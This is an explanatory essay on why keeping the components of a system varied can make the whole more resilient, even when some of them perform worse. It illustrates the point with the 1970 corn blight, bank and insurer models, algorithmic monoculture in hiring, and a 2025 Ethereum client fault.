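# The tradeoff between optimising autonomous components and keeping them varied for resilience

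## What are a system of systems, a monoculture and a sub-optimal component?

A system of systems is made up of components that can each operate on their own and often have separate owners and managers. Common examples are air defences, power grids, supply chains, automated ports and the Internet. Whoever equips such a system must decide how similar its components should be. If every component uses the best design available, each performs as well as it can, but all of them may share a hidden defect and fail at the same time. If the components use several designs, a single defect is less likely to stop the whole system, but some components perform less well than they could. Engineers, plant breeders and computer scientists have all encountered this tradeoff but use different terms for it, so this section begins by defining a few.

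### Components that can stand alone

Taken literally, "system of systems" covers almost any machine. A personal computer, for example, contains a disk drive and a monitor, which are themselves systems. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) narrowed the phrase with two tests. The first is operational independence, which means that each component can still do something useful for the people who run it when the whole is taken apart. The second is managerial independence, which means that the components do in fact run separately, under managers who acquired them separately and keep them going for their own purposes.

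A missile fails Maier's tests for a system of systems because one designer fits its motor, body and sensor to each other, and the motor is useless without the rest. An air defence network can pass because separate programme offices buy its radars, missile batteries and aircraft, sometimes for different armed services, and when the links between them break, the units fall back on working alone, down to a gunner with binoculars. The tests do not depend on size or distance. A network aboard one warship may qualify, while one that covers hundreds of square miles does not if a single authority buys it, commands it and removes whatever would let the parts work alone.

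A component can include people and still be independent. In *Systems of Systems*, Samad and Parisini (2011) allow that human operators may be part of a component, so a bank or a crewed aircraft can be a component, just as a robot can.

*Agent-Based Modeling of Systems of Systems* (Soyez, Morvan and colleagues, 2026) describes automated vehicles that move containers in ports such as Dublin and Le Havre. Each vehicle carries its own store of energy and monitors its own condition. The fleet at a quay divides the work among its vehicles, and when one cannot finish a task, another takes it over. Soyez and colleagues also set out a scale of central control used by the US Department of Defense, which has four types of system, from most to least centralised. A directed system serves set purposes under central management. An acknowledged system has a manager and common objectives, but its components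 keep their own budgets and aims. The members of a collaborative system cooperate more or less voluntarily, and a virtual system has no central management and no agreed purpose. The scale matters for variety because a directed system has somebody who can order the components to differ, while a virtual system has nobody with that authority.

### Spare components and different components

Maier observed that a system of systems always costs more than a single machine designed for the same purpose, because components that can work alone duplicate some of one another's abilities. It therefore starts out with some redundancy, which means having more components than the job needs. A system can be redundant even if its spare components are all identical.

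Suppose a hospital has ten backup generators of the same model, any one of which could carry the load. If each fails to start one time in a hundred, independently of the others, the chance that none starts is 0.01^10, or one in a hundred billion billion. Now suppose all ten controllers have the same software bug, which locks the starter on 29 February. None of the generators would start on that date. Adding a generator from another maker would help, even if it burned more fuel, but adding an eleventh of the same model would not.

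The ten generators form one class. A class is all the components that share a design and that the same fault can therefore disable. The bug is a shared fault, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A monoculture is a system in which all or nearly all components belong to one class. A system has variety, which other writers call heterogeneity or diversity, when it has several classes that can do the same job. A radar and a missile battery differ greatly, but they don't provide variety in this sense because neither can replace the other if it is lost.

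Systems engineers make the same distinction under other names. *System Resilience*, an article by Brtis, Cureton and colleagues in an online reference work for systems engineers, distinguishes physical redundancy, which uses identical elements, from functional redundancy, which achieves the same end by different means. *Examining Survivability of Systems of Systems* (Mekdeci, Ross and colleagues, 2011) lists redundancy and heterogeneity as separate design principles. It illustrates redundancy with a backup communications satellite and heterogeneity with the nuclear "triad" of land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, since a single countermeasure is unlikely to defeat all three.

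Whether two components belong to the same class depends on the fault. If two makers of generators buy their controllers from the same supplier, their products are in the same class for the February bug but in different classes for a weak crankshaft. Counting brands or owners can therefore overstate how much variety a system has.

### Resilience, reliability and robustness

Variety is a means to resilience, which is a system's ability to keep or regain its function after a fault, an attack or a change in conditions. Brtis and colleagues quote a working definition of resilience from the systems-engineering profession, "the ability to provide required capability when facing adversity", and name three ways to achieve it: avoiding the adversity, withstanding it and recovering from it.

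Resilience is easy to confuse with reliability and robustness. Reliability is the likelihood that a thing does its job for a given time under the conditions its designers expected. Robustness is its ability to keep working when those conditions vary. A port vehicle that runs for a year between breakdowns is reliable, and if it also runs in ice and salt spray, it is robust. Resilience concerns what happens after something has gone wrong. Suppose a faulty software update halts half the vehicles in the port. The port is resilient if containers keep moving at the rate the ships need, or if that rate returns before the delay does serious harm. A fleet of excellent but identical vehicles may have no such resilience, because the update halts every one of them. The port then suffers a collapse, which is the loss of the whole system's function because too few components still work.

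Writers disagree about what resilience covers. Mekdeci and colleagues use the word only for timely recovery, as one part of a broader "survivability", and treat the failure of a component from internal causes as a question of reliability. Brtis and colleagues include adversity from both inside and outside the system. Their wider definition suits shared faults better because a design flaw is inside the component, while its trigger, such as a virus, a date or the weather, often comes from outside. A definition that separates the two leaves out their combination.

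Measuring resilience is harder. If a single number is needed, Brtis and colleagues suggest the expected availability of the required capability, which is calculated by multiplying each scenario's probability by the capability's availability in that scenario and adding up the results. The figure is convenient, but it is an average. A port that falls short on one day in every hundred scores 99 per cent, and so does a port that works perfectly for ninety-nine years and then shuts for the whole of the hundredth, although the two are very different for the people who depend on them. Variety matters mainly for the second kind of failure, so an average alone can miss much of its benefit.

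### Two meanings of "sub-optimise"

The generator that burns more fuel is a sub-optimal component, meaning that it does worse on its own measure of performance than the best one available. In management, "sub-optimal" is also used in a different sense.

That sense goes back to operations research, the use of scientific method to choose among courses of action. Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, warned that an analyst who calculates with the wrong criterion answers the wrong question. In a lecture elaborating Hitch's argument, *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, McKean (1953) defined sub-optimisation as choosing among a fairly narrow list of options at an administrative level below the highest. This definition does not imply harm, and large organisations have to sub-optimise because no board can compare every possible use of every dollar at once. The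 danger is that lower levels will adopt the wrong criteria. A sales department may maximise sales per dollar of selling expense, a production department may minimise cost per unit, a foreman may minimise the number of rejects, and each may succeed while the firm's profits fall. McKean advised departments to apply the test that top executives would apply if they faced the same problem.

"To sub-optimise" now commonly means to perfect a part to the detriment of the whole, though that harm was originally only a risk of sub-optimising. A designer who chooses a sub-optimal component does the opposite, knowingly accepting a part that is below its best for the sake of the whole. The less fuel-efficient generator does worse on litres per hour, the measure a purchasing office would naturally use to assess generators one at a time. Only a measure that covers all eleven together can justify choosing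 it. It must still be able to carry the load, because a component that cannot do the job adds nothing, however different it is.

### The corn blight of 1970

The best-known agricultural case has all of these elements. American farmers grow corn (maize) from hybrid seed, the offspring of two inbred lines that a seed company plants in adjacent rows. The company has to stop the mother line from pollinating itself, usually by detasseling, which means removing the male flowers from the top of each plant. Detasseling by hand is laborious, and machines can remove so much greenery that they cut the line's potential seed yield by up to 40 per cent, according to *Development of a novel recessive genetic male sterility system*.

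Texas cytoplasm made the work unnecessary. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a gene in the Texas type left the mother line without viable pollen. Companies preferred it to other sources of male sterility because it did not break down in hot weather, according to Shike's *When the Corn Died*. It was the best component available. Breeders had discovered it in the 1940s, and seed companies used it widely from the early 1960s. By 1970, 85 to 90 per cent of the American crop carried it, according to an estimate in Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*.

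The gene also made the plant more susceptible to one race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, until then a minor disease in the United States. The many hybrids on sale differed in their other genes, but this did not protect them. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) explains that plants that are otherwise quite dissimilar are all vulnerable if they share one fatal trait. The plant pathologist Art Hooker saw the problem in the spring of 1970, writing that "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform", but by then the seed was ready for planting. The blight spread through the south-eastern states between February and June and had reached Minnesota and Ontario by late August. Near Vincennes, Indiana, one farm had fifteen acres of a new hybrid that its breeders had not yet put into Texas cytoplasm. The field stood out so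 clearly that farmers drove from all over to look at it.

Estimates of the damage vary. Bauer puts the harvest about 700 million bushels, or roughly 15 per cent, below the forecast of 4.8 billion, with yields of 71.7 bushels an acre instead of the expected 83.1. Drought caused part of that shortfall, so the figure overstates the damage done by the fungus alone. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, also estimates a 15 per cent loss and puts its cost at $1.0 billion at the time, while Shike estimates 25 per cent. Some fields lost nearly the whole crop.

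Recovery was quick, partly because of luck. For 1971 the industry had enough resistant and partly resistant seed to plant about half the crop. Some of the replacement seed came from stocks that workers had to detassel by hand. NDSU's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* records that these hybrids did not perform as well as the Texas ones had. But they resisted the disease, which makes them sub-optimal components in the sense above. Yields that year were the highest on record, which Bauer attributes mostly to late-summer weather that was too cool and dry for the fungus to build up.

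Textbooks have often treated the episode as a blunder by the breeders. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* disputes that, calling it an unlucky consequence of a useful technology. Bauer partly supports this defence, since nobody knew of the weakness when Texas cytoplasm was first used in the hybrids. But Bruns reports that the new race of the fungus had appeared in the Philippines in 1961, nine years before the epidemic. Even on the most charitable reading, luck determined only which weakness appeared and when. Anyone could have counted how much of the crop shared the same cytoplasm, and this exposure had built up without anyone needing to decide on it. Corn farms are a system of systems only in the loose, virtual sense, and each seed company had simply used the cheapest sound way to produce its seed.

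The companies saved the cost of detasseling for about a decade, and then the country lost roughly a seventh of a harvest in one summer. How much everyday performance is worth giving up to keep components from all failing together?

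## Why can choosing the best component everywhere weaken the whole?

How much everyday performance to give up has no general answer, and in some systems the right amount is none. The case for giving up any of it rests on four premises:

1. One class does better than the others on the local measure, meaning the one a buyer would use to judge a single component.
2. Components of the same class share faults, so one cause can disable all of them.
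3. Losing many components at once does more harm than losing the same number one at a time.
4. Other classes can do the same job and do not share those faults.

If all four premises hold, the best mix for the whole can include components that are not individually the best. It will not if the second class performs so much worse in ordinary conditions that the loss outweighs the protection it gives. The corn blight of 1970 fits all four premises. It fits the third because a country can make up for a poor crop in one county with a good crop in another, but has fewer other sources when fields in many states fail in the same summer.

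### Harm that adds up and harm that does not

The argument fails without the third premise, no matter how strongly the components' failures are correlated. Suppose a port runs 100 automated vehicles. Design A has a software fault that stops every A vehicle on one day in a hundred. Design B has a different, independent fault that stops every B vehicle on two days in a hundred. An all-A fleet loses 100 × 0.01 = 1 vehicle a day on average, while a fleet with fifty of each loses 50 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.02 = 1.5. If each stopped vehicle costs the port the same amount regardless of how many others have stopped, stoppages cost 50% more on average with the mixed fleet, with no offsetting benefit.

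This holds for any number of components and any pattern of failure, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, whether or not the events are linked. When harm adds up across components, expected harm is each component's chance of failing multiplied by the harm its failure does, summed over all components. Error correlation does not affect that total. A planner facing this kind of harm should therefore put every component in the most reliable class, even if the components in that class all fail together.

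Suppose the port can keep its ships moving slowly with fifty vehicles but has to turn them away with none. With the uniform fleet, the port closes on one day in 100. With the mixed fleet, it closes only when both faults occur on the same day, which happens on 0.01 × 0.02 of days, or one in 5,000. Suppose also that a closure does as much harm as C extra stopped vehicles, in addition to those actually stopped. The expected daily loss is then 1 + 0.01C for the uniform fleet and 1.5 + 0.0002C for the mixed fleet, and the two are equal when C is about 51. The port should therefore mix its fleet if losing all 100 vehicles on one day is more than about one and a half times as bad as losing 100 vehicles on separate days.

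Failures that happen together can also do less harm than the same number spread over many days. If the port needed all 100 vehicles every day, one missing vehicle would close it, so the operator would want failures to fall on as few days as possible. The uniform fleet would then be better on both counts.

### How much worse the second-best may be

Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, calculates when a second-best component is worth including. The components are machine-learning models that recommend how much nitrogen, phosphate and potash to apply, and different farms can use different models. Part of a model's error is shared by every farm that uses it, and the rest is specific to each farm. Over thousands of farms, the farm-specific errors cancel out, leaving the shared errors. Belgaid adds up each farm's own loss,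 then adds a penalty proportional to the square of the average error across all farms. This expresses the third premise mathematically, because it penalises errors more when they all point in the same direction than when they point in different directions.

Take two models with average squared errors r1 and r2, where r1 is the smaller. With many farms, moving the first few of them from the best model to the second-best lowers the total loss if

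λ > (r2 − r1) / (2ρ × r1)

Here λ is the weight of the collective penalty relative to the farms' own losses, and ρ is the fraction of a model's error that is common to its users. The numerator is the everyday loss from using the worse model, and the denominator is the shared error that switching can reduce. Suppose the second model's squared error is 20 per cent larger and a quarter of the error is common. The threshold is then 0.2 / (2 × 0.25) = 0.4. If λ is 2, well above the threshold, about 36 per cent of farms use the worse model in the best division.

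If λ is zero, harm adds up linearly and the worse model should get no farms. If the two models tend to make the same common errors, the overlap shrinks the denominator. With enough overlap, the fourth premise fails and no value of λ justifies the switch.

Belgaid also fitted the formula to nine families of models for Moroccan cereals. With ρ set at 0.25, the threshold ranged from 0.35 for silage maize, where the two best models performed almost equally well, to 2.34 for irrigated wheat. Belgaid then set λ at 20 and allowed the average error to rise by no more than 10 per cent. The best model was still used on 57 per cent of the silage maize farms and 92 per cent of the irrigated wheat farms, and the total modelled loss fell by 42 and 11 per cent respectively. Belgaid chose the values of λ and ρ for illustration rather than measuring them, so these percentages do not predict how much a real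 farming region would gain. But the results do show that the right amount of variety can be small, since only about one irrigated wheat farm in twelve used another model.

### When resilience requires worse components

Resilience requires sub-optimal components when one class is strictly the best and the system needs protection from faults shared across that class. Any other class the designer adds will then be worse on the local measure.

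Variety need not reduce accuracy where two classes are equally good. In Belgaid's formula, the threshold falls to zero when r1 equals r2, and an even split becomes the best choice as soon as shared errors carry any extra penalty. Variety can also come without a sacrifice where the best design differs from place to place. A port that needs one type of vehicle for steep ramps and another for long flat quays may end up with two classes by choosing the best for each. The two classes can back each other up as long as each can do the other's work if necessary.

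Software makers may even be able to produce equally good alternatives on purpose. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) proves that, for one family of learning methods, a developer with a single set of training data can produce several accurate models that are seldom all wrong about the same case. The developer runs the method repeatedly on the same data, with fresh random choices each time. If a single run is usually right about a given case, the chance that every model gets it wrong shrinks exponentially with the number of models.

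The proof does not cover gaps in the data. If a lender's records happen to contain nobody from some small group of creditworthy people, every model trained on those records may reject every member of the group. Cohen and colleagues showed that guarding against this without losing accuracy can take more data, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the chance of joint error that the developer will tolerate.

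### Banks that diversify in the same way

Making each bank safer can make the banking system less safe. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) compared the assets that each bank would like to hold with those that banks should hold to avoid many failures at once. A bank lowers its own chance of failure by spreading its money over several assets. But if many banks spread their money in similar ways, they hold much the same portfolio, and whatever causes one to fail can cause the rest to fail too.

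An invented example with two banks and two assets illustrates the steps. Each year, each asset independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding its value, a 9 per cent chance of losing 20 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of losing 40 per cent. A bank fails if it loses more than 12 per cent of its holdings.

A bank that puts all its money into one asset fails whenever that asset falls, which happens 10 per cent of the time. If it splits the money evenly between two assets, it survives a 20 per cent fall in one of them, because it loses only 10 per cent overall. Its chance of failure is then 2.8 per cent: 1 per cent that both assets fall (0.1 × 0.1), plus 1.8 per cent that one loses 40 per cent while the other holds (2 × 0.01 × 0.9). No other division is safer, so each bank concerned only with its own safety splits its money evenly.

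| | Both banks split evenly | Each bank holds a different asset |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 2.8% | 10% |
| Chance that both fail | 2.8% | 1% |
| Average number of failures a year | 0.056 | 0.2 |

Two evenly split banks have identical holdings, so they always fail together. Specialising makes each bank more than three times as likely to fail, but it cuts the chance of losing both by almost two-thirds. In this example, specialising is better only if losing both banks is more than ten times as bad as losing one. If it is only twice as bad, splitting evenly is much better.

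One reason to expect some such disproportion, according to Beale and colleagues, is that economic disruption tends to grow faster than the number of banks that fail together. In their model systems, the expected cost of multiple failures depends largely on how much risk the banks carry and how much their holdings differ. A regulator can calculate both from the exposures of individual banks. Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011) reports that they recommend "diverse diversification", meaning that regulators should encourage banks to differ from their competitors even if any one bank becomes more likely to fail. Regulators could do this, for instance, by making capital requirements depend on a bank's contribution to the common risk.

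These models show that the safety of each bank can conflict with the safety of the banking system, but not that the conflict is large in any actual country. The tenfold penalty in the example shows that the penalty for variety can be large. It is also easy to look for variety in the wrong place. If a hundred banks all hold the same broad mix of assets, each bank is varied internally, but the system is a monoculture.

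### Insurers that share a risk model

Insurers faced the same problem long before computers. In 1693 French privateers attacked an Anglo-Dutch merchant fleet at the Battle of Lagos and caused losses of about £1 million. A large part of London's young marine insurance business had underwritten that one fleet, and 33 underwriters went bankrupt. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2021) describes the episode as an early case of many firms misjudging the same risk together.

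Insurers estimate the damage from hurricanes, floods and earthquakes with computer models, mostly bought from outside vendors. Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurers, took effect in 2016 and requires firms to use certified risk models. Heinrich and colleagues argue that its strictness has helped push firms towards a handful of vendors. They cite surveys by the insurance regulator in Bermuda, a centre for catastrophe insurance. Between 2011 and 2017, the share of firms there that relied on a single vendor's model rose from 39 to 59 per cent, and the share that combined the models of all three main vendors fell from 21 per cent to zero. The surveys are good evidence of concentration but weaker evidence that Solvency II caused it, since Bermuda is outside the European Union and nearly half of the rise in single-vendor use came before 2016.

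Heinrich and colleagues studied the effects of such concentration with an agent-based simulation, in which many firms each follow their own rules and affect one another. Insurers collect premiums, pay claims and hold capital in reserve. They can buy cover from reinsurers, which insure insurers. Catastrophes strike each of four regions at random, about once in 33 years.

Every firm uses one risk model to decide how much business it can safely take on. Each of the four models underestimates the danger in a different region and overestimates it in the other three, so all four are equally accurate overall. In one version of the simulation, every firm used the same model. In the others, the firms were divided equally among two, three or four models. The researchers ran each version 400 times over 4,000 simulated months and discarded the first 1,200. They used the same sequences of catastrophes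 in every version so that only the number of models differed.

The number of occasions on which firms went bankrupt hardly changed between versions, but the number of firms that failed at once changed a great deal. The table gives the number of occasions, across all 400 runs, on which more than a tenth of all firms failed together.

| Risk models in use | With reinsurance | Without reinsurance |
|---|---|---|
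| One | 4,212 | 4,385 |
| Two | 3,013 | 2,453 |
| Three | 1,981 | 1,686 |
| Four | 1,561 | 1,229 |

When all firms used the same model, the worst events destroyed more than a third of the industry, but when firms used four different models, events rarely destroyed more than 27 per cent of it. This is because firms that share a model all hold too little capital against the same region, so a catastrophe there leaves them all without enough to cover their losses.

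Variety also helped in ordinary times. When firms used four models instead of one, there were about a fifth more active insurers and half as many risks that no insurer would cover. Heinrich and colleagues conclude that using too few models also lowers the industry's profits. Their detailed figures are for spare capital, which was 55 per cent higher among insurers and 76 per cent higher among reinsurers with four models. Premiums differed by less than 1 per cent.

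Reinsurance slightly reduced the number of large failures when all firms shared one model, but increased it when they used two or more. The increase occurred because a bankrupt reinsurer leaves the insurers it covered without protection, and trouble can then spread between firms whose own models differ. Even so, reinsurance reduced the number of uninsured risks in almost every version.

The simulation is good evidence that shared blind spots produce large joint failures even when each firm holds reserves and follows sensible rules. It does not show whether variety is worth a loss of accuracy, because the four models, which Heinrich and colleagues designed to err in different regions, were equally accurate. The researchers suggest that variety may be desirable even if one vendor's models are better than the rest, but they did not simulate that case or fit the simulated industry to data from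 real firms.

### A more accurate algorithm that leaves every firm worse off

Besides exposing many components to the same fault, uniformity can do harm when nothing goes wrong, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or buy a ranking from an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The recruiters judge independently, but if both firms buy the algorithm's ranking, they get the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list still available.

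A simplified version of the model has three candidates, worth 200, 100 and 0 to whoever hires them. A recruiter's list is correct 50 per cent of the time and the algorithm's list 53 per cent of the time. Otherwise, each list is in random order. The average results are as follows.

| Choice of the two firms | Average value of each firm's hire | Both firms together |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiter | 127.1 each | 254.2 |
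| One uses the algorithm, one its recruiter | 129.5 with the algorithm, 126.2 with the recruiter | 255.7 |
| Both use the algorithm | 126.5 each | 253.0 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. Switching from a recruiter to the algorithm raises the firm's average from 127.1 to 129.5 if the rival has a recruiter, and from 126.2 to 126.5 if the rival has the algorithm. So both firms switch, and both end up with worse hires than when they both used recruiters. The total is best when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses a recruiter. The firm with the recruiter is then the sub-optimal component. The pair hires better if that firm keeps its recruiter, but the firm itself would hire better by switching.

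Separate lists help because the second firm can hire a strong candidate whom the first overlooked. If both firms share a single list, the second hire is worth 100 on average. If they use two equally accurate recruiters instead, the second hire averages 167 when the first firm's list is wrong and the second's is right, and 50 when the reverse is true. These two situations are equally likely, so the gain of 67 in one outweighs the loss of 50 in the other. If the shared list is more accurate by a small enough margin, its advantage can't make up the difference.

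Kleinberg and Raghavan proved the general result under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better, on average, than its second. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to adopt, even though both would be better off if neither did. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes every driver's journey longer.

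The losses in their worked examples are modest. In one with three candidates, the firms' hires are worth about 4 per cent less than they would be with recruiters. In another with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The result also depends on the kind of mistakes in the rankings. Under one standard model of ranking, sharing a list makes no difference, and under another, with fifteen candidates, a firm can do better by using the same list as its rival. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms choosing their own sources of advice always achieve at least half the total value of the best arrangement, provided that no candidate has negative value and every source is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. This guarantee still allows losses much larger than those in the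 examples.

The benefit of independent judgement can be much larger when there are many firms. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modelled a labour market in which a strong applicant whom one firm underrates has many other chances. If very large errors of assessment are rare enough, almost all the jobs go to the best applicants as the number of firms grows, even if each firm's own assessment is much less accurate than a shared algorithm. But under a shared algorithm, an applicant who impresses one firm impresses them all, so those who get jobs get them at the firms they like most. In that sense, applicants as a group do better under the shared algorithm. Whether uniformity weakens the whole can therefore depend on whose results count. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue more broadly that shared algorithms are less harmful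 than their critics suppose.

The hiring result holds without the third premise. Kleinberg and Raghavan measure the whole by the sum of the values of the people hired, so harm adds up, and uniformity is still worse. In the additive version of the port example, linked failures made no difference because each stopped vehicle did the same harm whatever happened to the others. But firms that hire from one pool affect one another directly, because the value of a firm's ranking depends on whom its rival has already hired. The harm in hiring is also harder to detect. When a shared fault stops everything, there is a record of it, but firms that share an algorithm fill every post and see no breakdown. They could discover the loss only by comparing their hires with those of similar firms that had ranked the candidates separately.

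## How much does variety lower the chance of collapse?

In the port example, mixing two designs cut closures from one day in 100 to one in 5,000. The mix worked so well because the port could keep its ships moving with half its vehicles. Many systems need more than half of their components, and adding a second design to them can make a collapse more likely.

### A delivery fleet with one, two or three designs

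Suppose a city relies on 300 driverless delivery vehicles to supply its pharmacies and food shops, and needs at least 180 of them (60 per cent) running. Each design has a 2 per cent chance per year of a fault that stops every vehicle of that design. Faults in different designs are independent, and any two in the same year overlap.

If all 300 vehicles share one design, a single fault stops them all. The chance of collapse is 2 per cent a year.

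If the city buys 150 vehicles of each of two designs, a fault in either design leaves 150 running, 30 fewer than the city needs. The chance that neither design fails is 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, so the chance of collapse is 3.96 per cent, almost twice that of the uniform fleet.

With 100 vehicles of each of three designs, one fault leaves 200 running, which is enough, but a second leaves too few. The chance that exactly two designs fail is 3 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.001176, because there are three possible pairs. The chance that all three fail is 0.02³ = 0.000008. The chance of collapse is the sum, about 0.12 per cent, or one year in 845.

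The expected number of stopped vehicles is 300 × 0.02 = 6 a year in all three cases, because linked failures do not change the average. Variety spreads the same losses over more occasions, so it prevents collapses only if the city can withstand each one.

| Designs, in equal numbers | Faults needed for a collapse | Chance of collapse in a year | Chance that any design stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% | 2% |
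| 2 | 1 | 3.96% | 3.96% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.12% | 5.88% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.23% | 7.76% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.008% | 9.61% |

Adding a fourth design nearly doubles the risk. With 75 vehicles of each design, faults in two designs still leave too few vehicles, and there are now six pairs of designs that could fail instead of three. A fifth design greatly reduces the risk because the city can then survive faults in any two designs.

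Assuming that faults in the same year always overlap overstates the risk for fleets with three or more designs. If each fault lasts a week and can start at any time, two in the same year overlap only about one time in 26. The three-design fleet would then collapse about one year in 22,000. The figures for one and two designs would not change, because a single fault is enough to collapse those fleets.

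### When the extra designs are worse

Now suppose that design A keeps its 2 per cent fault rate, while designs B and C each have a higher rate, q. With 100 vehicles of each, the city's deliveries collapse if B and C both fail, which has a chance of q², or if A fails along with exactly one of them, which has a chance of 2 × 0.02 × q × (1 − q). Together these come to

0.04q + 0.96q²

If B and C are twice as fault-prone as A, q is 4 per cent and the chance of collapse is 0.31 per cent, less than a sixth of the uniform fleet's 2 per cent. The two fleets are equally risky when q is 12.5 per cent, since 0.04 × 0.125 + 0.96 × 0.125² = 0.005 + 0.015 = 0.02. Even if B and C were six times as likely to fail as A, the city would therefore be slightly safer from collapse with the mixed fleet than with A alone.

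Partial stoppages would become a nuisance long before that point. With q at 12.5 per cent, exactly one design would fail in about 23 per cent of years, and an average of 27 vehicles would stop each year instead of 6. With q at 4 per cent, one design would fail in about 9 per cent of years, and an average of 10 vehicles would stop. Whether avoiding most collapses justifies four more stopped vehicles in an average year depends on how much each kind of failure harms the city.

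### How large a class can safely be

A system that needs a fraction t of its components can lose up to 1 − t of them without collapsing. Any class larger than that can cause a collapse alone, however varied the rest are. The city needs 60 per cent of its vehicles, so the limit for any one class is 40 per cent, or 120 vehicles.

A fleet with 150 vehicles of design A and 75 each of B and C breaks this limit. It collapses whenever A fails, and also when B and C fail together. If all three designs have a 2 per cent fault rate, the chance of collapse is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02² = 2.04 per cent, slightly higher than the 2 per cent for a fleet with only one design. A purchasing office that only counted designs would think this fleet was as safe as one with 100 of each.

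The city does not need equal numbers of each design. With 120 vehicles of A, 120 of B and 60 of C, it can survive any one fault but cannot survive two. The same is true with 100 of each, so the chance of collapse is still 0.12 per cent. If C is the worst design, the city can use fewer of it without raising the risk of collapse.

Spare vehicles can take the place of a third design. If the city buys 180 vehicles of A and 180 of B, either class can do the whole job, so the fleet collapses only if both designs have a fault. The probability of that is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent. This takes 60 more vehicles than before, but adding the same 60 to a uniform fleet would leave its risk at 2 per cent.

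All these figures rest on independent faults. Suppose that a tenth of each design's fault chance comes from one cause common to all three, such as a mapping service that every maker uses. The common cause then has a 0.2 per cent chance of stopping everything, and each design keeps a 1.8 per cent chance of a fault of its own. With 100 vehicles of each design, the chance of collapse is

0.002 + 0.998 × (3 × 0.018² × 0.982 + 0.018³) ≈ 0.0030

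or about 0.30 per cent, two and a half times the earlier figure. The common cause accounts for two-thirds of it. Going from three designs to five would now lower the risk only to 0.21 per cent, where it would have fallen to 0.008 per cent without the common cause, and no number of designs could bring it below 0.2 per cent.

Variety protects a system in proportion to the number of separate faults needed to cause a collapse. Raising that number from one to two lowers the risk a lot, and this happens once the largest class of components is small enough that the system can survive losing it. After that, causes of failure shared by all the classes soon limit the benefit, and removing one of them lowers the risk more than adding another class. Measured correlations between the classes' errors indicate how large the shared risk is in practice.

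### A client fault on Ethereum

Ethereum is one of the few working systems against which this rule can be checked. It is a blockchain, a public ledger that many separately owned computers maintain together. Its validators are participants who have deposited some of the network's currency, ether (ETH). They take turns adding a block of transactions, with one turn, or slot, every twelve seconds, and they vote on one another's blocks. When validators holding two-thirds of the deposits have voted for a stretch of the ledger, the network finalises it, and reversing it after that would destroy a large part of the deposits.

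Each validator runs a consensus client, which handles the voting, and an execution client, which checks the transactions. Separate teams write these programs to a common specification, and each validator's owner chooses which to run. Finality requires two-thirds of the vote, so the network can lose at most one-third. About 3 per cent of validators are absent on an ordinary day, which lowers the safe limit for any one client's share to about 31 per cent.

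On 4 December 2025, the day after the Fusaka upgrade, nearly all the validators running the Prysm consensus client dropped out. *Mainnet postmortems*, by Prysm's developer Offchain Labs, traces the fault to votes from computers that were probably out of step with the network. These votes referred to a block from the previous epoch, a period of 32 slots. To check each one, Prysm replayed past blocks to rebuild an old state of the ledger. Some machines tried to do this more than 700 times at once and ran out of capacity. The faulty code had run on test networks for a month without the fault appearing.

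Voting participation fell from about 97 per cent to 77 per cent, according to *Post Fusaka issues summary*, a drop that roughly matched Prysm's share of the network. Offchain Labs puts the lowest point at 75 per cent. Over 42 epochs, or about four and a half hours, 248 of 1,344 slots passed without a block, and validators missed about 382 ETH in voting rewards. Data Always (2025), in *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers*, found that the fraction of missed slots peaked above 30 per cent. A class with about a fifth of the components had failed almost completely, but participation stayed above the threshold and the network never stopped finalising, as the rule predicts.

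In May 2023 Prysm had about 33 per cent of the network. With that share, the same fault would have cut participation to 0.97 × 0.67, or 65 per cent, just short of the two-thirds the network needs.

### The same fault in the largest client

Lighthouse was the largest consensus client by December 2025. Its exact share is unknown because validators do not have to declare which client they run. Data Always (2025) estimated it in *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* from requests that validators sent to a relay, a service that passes them ready-made blocks. Validators using Lighthouse alone accounted for 39 per cent of all slots, or 45 per cent of the slots in which the relay received a request. Offchain Labs cites another estimate that puts Lighthouse above 56 per cent.

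If a fault had silenced Lighthouse as completely as this one silenced Prysm, participation would have fallen below two-thirds on every estimate.

| Source of the estimate | Lighthouse's share | Participation without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data Always, all slots | 39% | 59% |
| Data Always, slots with a request | 45% | 53% |
| Offchain Labs, citing Miga Labs | 56% | 43% |

The network would then have stopped finalising. If Lighthouse's users had recovered as quickly as Prysm's did, finality would have returned after roughly two hours. Many more blocks would have gone missing, and validators would probably have lost at least twice as much in rewards. They would also have started to lose part of their deposits, because after four epochs without finality Ethereum begins an "inactivity leak", in which penalties on absent validators grow with the square of time.

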